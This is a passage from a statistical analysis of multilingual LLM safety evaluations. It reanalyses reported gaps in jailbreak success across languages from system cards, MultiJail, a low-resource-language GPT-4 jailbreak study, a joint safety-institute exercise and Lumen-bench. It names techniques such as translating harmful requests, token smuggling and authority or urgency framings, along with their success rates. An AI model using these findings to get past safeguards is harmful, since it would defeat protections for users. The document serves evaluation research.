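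Showing that no language is worse than English requires all 20 tests to pass, whereas in the search for gaps, a false alarm in any one test is enough to produce a false claim. If all 20 languages are as safe as English and the tests are independent, each with 80% power, the chance that all of them pass is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. To raise that chance to 80%, each test needs a power of 0.8^(1/20), or 98.9%. This replaces 0.84 in the formula with 2.29 and raises the sample to roughly 1,500 prompts per language.

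| True failure rate in every language | Margin, in points | Prompts for one language to pass | Prompts per language for all 20 to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 606 | 1,515 |
| 2% | 1 | 2,424 | 6,060 |
| 1% | 1 | 1,224 | 3,061 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 12,400 | 30,900 |

The tests aren't independent because they share the English result, so languages tend to pass or fail together. If each language has its own 606 prompts, the chance that all 20 pass is about 28%, compared with 1% if the tests were independent, and reaching an 80% chance takes about 1,300 prompts per language instead of 1,515. An unusually low English failure count can still make the whole claim fail, which is another reason to collect extra English data.

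No correction is needed only when the claim is about all 20 languages together. A team that tests 20 languages and reports whichever ones pass is making a separate claim about each, so it does need a correction. If every language were worse than English by exactly the margin, at least one would pass by luck up to 64% of the time with independent tests. *PRISM* corrects for this by using 98% intervals for its five comparisons, which divides the 5% by five. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested all 28 pairs among its eight top-scoring models, each at the 5% level with a 5-point margin. That level is right for claiming that all eight are equivalent, but too lenient for picking out individual pairs.

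### Parity in Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish *system cards*, documents that report the safety tests they ran on a new model. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the share of harmless responses to harmful requests in seven languages and calls the differences between languages minimal. The card omits error bars and counts for individual languages, but a reader can estimate them.

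The overall rate is 97.84% (±0.12%). The card doesn't define the ± in the sections on harmful requests. A separate English test has 1,000 prompts in each policy area (there were 14 areas in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6), and its ± figures match 95% intervals. If the ±0.12% is also a 95% interval, the seven languages had about 56,000 answers, or 8,000 each. The rates average results with and without the model's "thinking" mode, so those answers probably come from about 4,000 prompts per language. The last column below uses a sample size of 4,000 and treats the languages as independent. The sample sizes, gaps and limits are all reconstructed.

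| Language | Failure rate | Gap from English, in points | Upper limit for the gap (one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.36% | | |
| Chinese | 2.47% | 0.11 | 0.7 |
| French | 2.22% | −0.14 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 2.10% | −0.26 | 0.3 |
| Russian | 2.03% | −0.33 | 0.2 |
| Korean | 1.99% | −0.37 | 0.2 |
| Hindi | 1.94% | −0.42 | 0.1 |

All six languages pass a 1-point margin, so the data support the joint claim that none is more than 1 point worse than English, and "minimal" is a fair description of these averages. Even if the ±0.12% were a single standard error, which would mean only about 2,100 answers per language, the limit for Chinese would be 0.9 points.

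The claim covers seven widely spoken languages and an average over all types of harm. The model failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal and controlled substances, so this area probably accounts for most of the failures. The average could easily hide a serious gap in another area. For example, if there were 16 policy areas of equal size and the failure rate for one type of weapon rose from 0.2% in English to 5% in Korean, the Korean average would rise by only 0.3 points. Showing parity for weapons would require a separate test with its own margin.

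The Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, shows that the result of a non-inferiority test can depend on whether the margin is set in points or as a ratio. An older model in its table, Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed on 1.40% of the English requests and 2.91% of the Korean ones. With 8,000 answers per language, the 90% interval for the gap would be 1.1 to 1.9 points (reconstructed). Korean would pass a 2-point margin even though its failure rate is about twice the English rate. Opus 4.6 itself failed most often in English, at 0.89% compared with 0.13% in Arabic. Every other language easily passes a non-inferiority test against English, but an attacker could still use English.

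Two later Anthropic cards, one for Claude Opus 4.8 in May and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, give only pooled rates for the same seven languages, which can't support any claim of parity. Fable 5.1's overall failure rate of 5.33%, measured without a system prompt, could come from rates of about 5% in every language, or 3% in six of them and 19% in the seventh.

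The cards also compare new models with older ones, and sometimes treat a non-significant difference as similarity. For longer conversations, the Opus 4.6 card calls two models "quantitatively quite similar" because no risk area showed a significant difference. The test had 98 scenarios across 10 areas, with ten conversations per scenario, or about 100 conversations per area. Even if those were all independent, the test would miss a fall in appropriate behavior from 90% to 80% about half the time.

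In the September card, Mythos 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% (±6%) of longer conversations about child safety, compared with 89% (±5%) for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes the results as within the margin of error. If the ± figures are 95% intervals, the 90% interval for the decline, reconstructed from them, runs from −1.6 to 11.6 points, so the new model would pass a non-inferiority test only with a margin of about 12 points. Comparing each model only with its predecessor also allows a slow decline. If each release may be 1 point worse than the last, the score can fall 5 points over five releases without any of them failing a test, so a developer should also compare each new model with a fixed reference.

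## Which reported gaps exceed the noise

The first widely cited claims that language models are less safe outside English were based on gaps of tens of percentage points. Later studies often test models that fail less and report gaps of only a few points, so the number of prompts and the way researchers chose each comparison matter much more.

### Two studies from 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated AdvBench's 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and sent them to GPT-4. Later papers, including the one by Bonás and colleagues, quote the result that translating the requests into low-resource languages raised the attack's success rate from under 1% to 79%.

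The 79% counts a request as successful if GPT-4 helped in at least one of four languages: Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. Zulu had the highest success rate of any single language, at 53% (276 of the 520 requests), compared with 1% in English (5 requests). Both counts are reconstructed. The Wilson intervals are 49% to 57% for Zulu and 0.4% to 2.2% for English, so neither noise nor choosing the worst of 12 languages can explain the gap. Extra attempts alone can't explain the 79% either, because four attempts in English, each with a 1% success rate, would have succeeded on at most 4% of the requests.

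Yue Deng and colleagues' MultiJail results for ChatGPT are almost as clear. The counts reconstructed from the reported rates are 2 failures in English and 89 in Bengali on the same 315 prompts. McNemar's exact p-value is far below one in a billion, whether or not the two English failures recurred in Bengali. The gap is 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 23 to 33.

Translation errors are a more plausible objection. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers checked MultiJail's Bengali, Chinese and Thai prompts and rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. Even if all 40 were in Bengali and each caused a false failure, they would account for less than half of the gap.

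Bonás and colleagues also quote an unsafe rate of 80.92% from Deng and colleagues for translated prompts combined with adversarial instructions. That figure should be compared with the rate for English prompts with the same instructions, not with the 0.63% for English prompts without them.

### English privacy in the joint exercise

In the safety institutes' joint exercise, reported in January 2026, two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered each prompt once in each of ten languages, and human annotators judged whether the answers were acceptable. The report gives the results for "Model A" and "Model B" but does not identify which is which.

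Answers in English were usually slightly safer than those in the other languages. Privacy questions were an exception that Vij and colleagues call surprising. The share of acceptable answers to these questions was about 8 percentage points lower in English than in the best other language for Model A, and about 14 points lower for Model B.

The "best other language" is the highest of up to nine noisy rates, so it would probably score higher than English even if all ten languages were equally safe. Averaged over all types of harm, the acceptability rate was 85.1% for Model A and 73.7% for Model B. At those rates, 148 privacy prompts give standard errors of 2.9 and 3.6 points. The highest of nine independent rates is on average 1.49 standard errors above the true value, so picking the highest rate would alone produce an average gap of about 4 points for Model A and 5 for Model B.

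Chance would produce a gap of at least 8 points about 14% of the time for Model A, and a gap of at least 14 points about 2% of the time for Model B. All these figures are reconstructed and assume that the languages are independent. But the languages share their prompts, which reduces the noise. With the correlation of 0.28 found earlier for multilingual mathematics, these probabilities fall to about 7% and 0.5%.

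Privacy was also one of five types of harm, so with two models such an exception could have appeared in ten places. A Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.5%. Model A's gap is clearly not significant at that level, and Model B's is borderline at best. The agreement between the models adds little evidence, because they answered the same prompts and shared the same English labeling.

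Cantonese and Farsi had only 48 of the 148 privacy prompts, which makes their standard errors about 1.8 times as large. If the comparison included them, one could more easily come out best by chance.

The English labels may be a bigger problem than the sampling noise. In English, the judge and the human annotators disagreed most on privacy. In many of these cases the model gave a warning, then shared the information anyway, which the judge accepted and the humans did not. Different people labeled each language, and some languages had only one annotator. In one example, a user asked for a named student's exam results and a model asked for more details about the student. The English annotator marked this unacceptable because the model should have refused outright. If the English annotators were stricter than the others, both models would look worse in English, as they do in the results.

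Vij and colleagues say that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, which leaves up to a fifth that came from the evaluators. The simplest check would be to have bilingual annotators relabel the English privacy answers and those in the best other language, without seeing the original labels.

### What the judge would have reported

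The 18.9% disagreement between the judge and humans was in Japanese. The human labels took precedence, so it doesn't directly affect the published safety rates, but it shows how different those rates would have been if the participants had relied on the judge.

The Japanese team published the full counts for 400 prompts on general harms. For the first model, the humans found 81 unacceptable answers and the judge found 41. For the second, the humans found 30 and the judge found 11. The judge never rejected an answer that the humans accepted, so its specificity in this sample was 100%, but its sensitivity was 51% for the first model and 37% for the second (reconstructed). A judge-only evaluation would have put the first model's failure rate at 10% instead of 20%. That 10-point error is larger than the English privacy gap for Model A.

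Even these figures may overstate the judge's reliability, because the annotators could see its verdict and the model's identity. The Japanese team recommends hiding both in future exercises.

### Stronger and weaker gaps in the same exercise

The exercise gives better evidence about prompt injections, where results were worse in non-English languages. The table shows the results reported with enough information to calculate an interval. The Japanese counts and all the gaps and intervals are reconstructed.

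| Comparison with English | Failures | Prompts | Gap, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese injections, first model | 160 against 66 | 251 | 37 | 29 to 45 |
| Japanese injections, second model | 83 against 58 | 251 | 10 | 2 to 18 |
| Korean injections, both models | 98 only in Korean, 29 only in English | 251 for each model | 14 | 8 to 20 |
| Japanese privacy questions, first model | 4 against 5 | 48 | −2 | −15 to 11 |

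The first Japanese gap would remain significant after any reasonable correction. The second has an unpaired p-value of about 0.013, so it would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine languages, although a paired test might give stronger evidence.

Korean is the only language for which the report gives both of the discordant counts needed for McNemar's test. The counts are 98 and 29, and the approximate version of the test gives a z-score of 6.1. Both models answered the same prompts, so their results may not be independent. If the models always behaved alike, the counts would contain only half as much information, but the z-score would still be 4.3. The counts exclude 19 further cases in which an attack appeared to succeed only in Korean because the evaluators had judged the answers differently.

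In 21 of 496 cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not, but the report doesn't give the number of cases that went the other way. The difference would be significant at the 5% level if that number were 9 or fewer.

In the last row of the table, the models' acceptability rates were 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer. The Japanese team says this suggests "slightly safer responses for Japanese" but asks for a larger set of queries. The rates come from the automatic judge, which missed half or more of the Japanese failures in the other dataset.

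The French results show why the number of prompts matters as well as the size of the gap. Both models did 8 to 10 percentage points better in English on prompt injections and 6 to 8 points better in French on questions about private information. The first gap is 20 to 25 prompts out of 251, but the second is only 2 or 3 out of 36. Even a 3 to 0 split, with no prompt favoring English, has a p-value of 0.25.

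### An item-response model of refusals

The May 2026 Stanford study by Zhang and colleagues is far larger. It tested 16 models from five companies, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, on the 315 MultiJail requests in ten languages. The researchers ran most models at four sampling settings, which gave 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to every prompt from each configuration. GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million answers.

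The analysis uses *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to separate the ability of a test-taker from the difficulty of a question. Here the test-taker is a model configuration and a correct answer is a safe one. The model is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

θ is the configuration's general robustness, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in the given language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language for all models, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safe configurations from unsafe ones.

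Suppose α is 1, a configuration has a robustness of 2, and a prompt has a difficulty of 0. The chance of a safe answer in English is then σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt and another 1 to this one, the chance falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. When α is the same for every prompt, the model is a form of the logistic mixed model described earlier.

The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from all its τ values would leave every predicted probability unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore selected 40 *anchor* prompts that seemed to behave similarly across languages and held their τ values close to zero. For the other prompts they used a *horseshoe prior*, which pulls most values towards zero but lets a few stay large, much like the heavy-tailed priors for language effects.

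The researchers fixed all the language terms at zero for English, then checked this choice by using each of the other nine languages as the reference. The ranking of the configurations changed little. The list of the 100 prompt-language pairs with the highest τ changed much more, and lists from two different reference languages shared only about 55 pairs on average (reconstructed).

One finding from that list depends heavily on a single request. Theft has the highest average τ of any type of harm, 4.02 over 18 prompt-language pairs, but seven of those pairs are translations of one question about how to hot-wire a car, with τ values from 5.03 to 8.56. Without them, the average for theft drops to 2.1 (reconstructed), slightly below the 2.17 for discrimination, which the paper treats as a low-τ category. The Bengali version is about how to warm up a car instead. A clustered analysis would have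 counted the seven translations as one request, and it would have made sense to have a translator check that request first.

### Models that fail most in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest failure rate in English, contrary to the usual expectation. These were all 16 from Grok, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude.

The 61 configurations are not 61 separate pieces of evidence about language models. Changing the temperature barely changed a model's estimated robustness, which differed by 0.044 on average between two settings of one model and by 0.465 between different models with similar failure rates. Treating the configurations as independent gives a Wilson interval of 25% to 49% for the share that fail most in English. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, and 6 of 16 failed most in English. The interval for that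 share is 19% to 61%. (Both intervals are reconstructed.)

English was the worst language for 6 of the 16 models. If all ten languages were equally safe, it would be worst for about one model in ten. The chance of it being worst for at least 6 would then be only 0.3% if the models were independent, but four of the six are versions of Grok, so they probably aren't. There is strong evidence that some models fail most in English, but we can't infer much from it about what share of all models do.

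On a second benchmark, XSafety, English was again the weakest language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But the list gained eight GPT configurations and lost eight Grok ones. Some change was likely because six of the ten languages were new and each prompt had only one answer. The result supports the claim that English can be the weakest language, but it doesn't support a stable list of the models for which this is true.

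The evidence for Grok is the most detailed. Over all its configurations, the failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, each from 50,400 answers. These answers come from only 315 requests, so they may not be independent. If they were independent, the gap would be about 41 standard errors. In the worst case, each request either always fails or never does within a language, and its results in the two languages are unrelated. The standard error of the gap is then 3.0 points, and the 95% interval is 3.9 to 15.5 points (reconstructed).

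Even then the p-value is about 0.001, right at the Bonferroni threshold for all 45 pairs of languages. Correcting for all 45 is appropriate because English and Bengali had the highest and lowest rates. Any positive correlation between the languages would strengthen the result, so Grok's gap almost certainly exceeds sampling noise.

Most of the gap between English and Bengali comes from the versions that don't reason before answering, which failed on 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali ones. The reasoning versions failed on 10.0% and 6.8%. Under the same worst-case assumptions, that 3.2-point gap is only 1.5 standard errors, so telling whether it exceeds the noise requires a paired analysis of the individual prompts.

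Zhang and colleagues also checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the questions. A smaller model classified 330 of the 50,400 Bengali answers as comprehension failures. Removing these and the blocked requests raised the Bengali rate by only 0.2 points.

### Ordering languages at a 3% failure rate

DeepSeek's four configurations had failure rates of 2.9% to 3.0%, averaged over all ten languages. For a single language, that is about nine failures in 315 prompts. Agreement between the configurations suggests a correlation of about 0.6 between answers to the same prompt. At that correlation, the standard error for each language is about 0.75 percentage points, even with 40 answers per prompt.

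If DeepSeek's true failure rate were 3% in every language, the ten measured rates would typically run from about 1.8% to 4.2%. To be significant after Bonferroni correction, a language's difference from English would need to be around 3 points, such as 6% against 3%. These figures are reconstructed and assume the languages are independent; using the same prompts in every language narrows them somewhat. A ranking of DeepSeek's languages by safety would therefore be mostly noise, unless one or two stood far apart from the rest.

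English came out worst at all four settings, but these results are not independent because all four settings used the same model and prompts. A few requests that happen to work better in English would affect every setting.

The choice of judge also matters more at such low rates. For the standard DeepSeek configuration, one run through the prompts gave a failure rate of about 2.8% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 3.6% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 1.95% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The range across judges is 1.65 percentage points, similar to the differences between languages that a ranking would depend on.

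### Eight comparisons in Lumen-bench

In Lumen-bench (October 2026), models receive harmful workplace requests and can act on them with software tools. Bonás and colleagues tested 30 models on 108 scenarios in five languages. They used two system prompts, an *ethical* one with an instruction to refuse harmful requests and a *neutral* one without it.

The comparison of Hindi with English uses a *signed-rank test* on the difference between each model's two failure rates. The test ranks the nonzero differences by size and checks whether the positive ones hold more of the high ranks than chance would explain. Each model counts once, so a single model with a huge gap can't determine the result. Llama 3.1 8B had such a gap, failing on 1.23% of English requests and 40.22% of Hindi ones even with the ethical prompt.

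The paper corrects for four languages under each prompt separately, but its abstract reports the significant languages from both prompts together, so the correction should cover all eight comparisons. The table shows the effect of this change, using unadjusted and eight-comparison p-values reconstructed from the published ones.

| System prompt and language | Models above, below and tied with English | Unadjusted p | Holm, four comparisons | Holm, eight comparisons |
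|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical, Hindi | 14, 4, 12 | 0.0015 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Ethical, Portuguese | 14, 5, 11 | 0.0022 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Ethical, Spanish | 10, 8, 12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Ethical, Mandarin | 7, 9, 14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Neutral, Hindi | 18, 8, 4 | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.059 |
| Neutral, Portuguese | 13, 11, 6 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Neutral, Spanish | 22, 4, 4 | 0.0008 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
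| Neutral, Mandarin | 19, 7, 4 | 0.079 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

When all eight tests are treated as one family, the Hindi gap under the neutral prompt is no longer significant, but the other three gaps still are. The paper's own checks also show that the Hindi result is fragile. Its p-value rises to as much as 0.061 when the analysis leaves out one model, 0.081 when it leaves out one type of harm, and 0.091 when it leaves out the two models with missing results.

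The tests were one-sided, so they could only detect languages where models did worse than in English. A two-sided test would be easier to defend, because the Stanford study found several models that fail most in English. It would roughly double the p-values. The neutral Hindi result would then not be significant even in a family of four, at 0.07, while the other three would remain significant in a family of eight.

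A significant result can also be small. Among the 28 models with complete results, the average gap under the ethical prompt was 2.0 points in Hindi and 0.4 points in Portuguese. Under the neutral prompt, Spanish was 3.5 points worse than English on average.

The signed-rank test treats the models as a sample and the 108 scenarios as fixed. It therefore supports the claim that other, similar models would also do worse on these scenarios in Hindi, but not that they would do worse on other Hindi requests. The 30 models also aren't fully independent, because eight are versions of Qwen. Apart from the Portuguese originals, each scenario has only one translation, which a language model wrote and no bilingual reviewer systematically checked.

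### Encodings and mixed languages

The joint exercise tested 16 prompt-injection techniques with only about 16 prompts each. In French, both models gave acceptable answers to more than 90% of the prompts that used *token smuggling*, which hides a forbidden request in altered or encoded text, but to only 20% of those that manipulated the output format.

If these rates came from 15 and 3 acceptable answers out of 16, the Wilson intervals are 72% to 99% and 7% to 43% (reconstructed). Fisher's p-value is about 0.00004, which remains significant after correction for all 120 pairs of techniques. Smaller differences, such as 15 acceptable answers against 12 (p = 0.33), can't be distinguished from noise. The Korean team therefore asks for more examples of some techniques, such as attacks that repeat a token many times.

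Those intervals cover the techniques as tested, each with its own requests. To measure the effect of an encoding alone, an evaluator would have to send the same requests in plain text and in encoded form, and check that the model can decode them. One French prompt hid a question about the first crewed moon landing in a simple letter-substitution code. The model decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and the annotators counted the answer as acceptable only because the model had misunderstood.

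Prompts that mix two languages raise similar problems. Before the study described earlier, Zhou and colleagues ran a small pilot that also translated either the instruction or the harmful content. For 53 requests, the two versions had different numbers of translated parts, because a qualifying phrase was translated along with the harmful content, while for another 38 both versions had the same number.

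In the unequal group, Gemini gave unsafe answers 13.2 percentage points more often when the harmful content was the translated part. The discordant requests split 8 to 1, with an exact p-value of 0.039. In the equal group they split 3 to 3, so the gap was zero. The difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 8.4 points and a p-value of about 0.12 (reconstructed), so the pilot doesn't show that the groups differ or that the extra translated phrase caused the first gap.

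These counts treat a request as unsafe if either of its two answers was unsafe. When only the first answer is counted, the gap is 5.7 points in the unequal group and 7.9 points in the equal group. When only the second is counted, the gap is 11.3 points in the unequal group and zero in the equal group. Zhou and colleagues drew no causal conclusion from the pilot and used it only as a reason to translate equal numbers of parts in the main study.

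### Framings

Lumen-bench also tests five framings, each adding one sentence of social pressure to a request. For example, the user may claim that a vice president wants it done urgently, that the legal department has approved it, or that everyone in the office does it this way. With 108 scenarios per framing and the 12% failure rate for unframed requests under the neutral prompt, an unpaired comparison for one model in one language could detect a gap of about 15 points with 80% power (reconstructed). The framings changed the average failure rate by at most 3 points, so their effects can't be detected in the results for individual models.

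Bonás and colleagues therefore pooled 27 models in a logistic regression and clustered the standard errors by model. They left out three models that never failed. The odds of failure for each framing, relative to the appeal to authority, were:

| Framing | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed approval | 1.12 | 0.96 to 1.30 |
| Small extension of something already approved | 1.04 | 0.89 to 1.21 |
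| Urgency | 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| No framing | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.88 |
| "Everyone does it" | 0.53 | 0.43 to 0.67 |

The intervals don't separate authority from either claimed approval or a small extension, so the data can't show which of the three is most effective. The data do support the claim that authority works better than no framing and better than "everyone does it." The intervals account for variation between models but not between scenarios, so a new set of scenarios could give somewhat different results.

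The system prompt, also a kind of framing, had a much larger effect. Replacing the ethical prompt with the neutral one raised the failure rate from 2.76% to 13.64%. The odds ratio is 11.5, with an interval of 6.5 to 20.1.

The study also tested whether the effect of each of the five framings differed between English and each of four other languages. This took 20 tests under each of the two system prompts, and none was significant after Holm's correction. Five of the 40 tests had unadjusted p-values below 0.05, compared with the two expected by chance.

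This doesn't show that the framings work equally well in every language. The largest difference under the ethical prompt was for the authority framing in Hindi, which raised the failure rate by 1.48 percentage points more than in English. Converting its p-value into an approximate standard error and correcting for 20 tests gives an interval of about −0.7 to 3.7 points (reconstructed). The average Hindi failure rate under that prompt was about 5%, so the interval still includes effects large enough to matter to a safety team.
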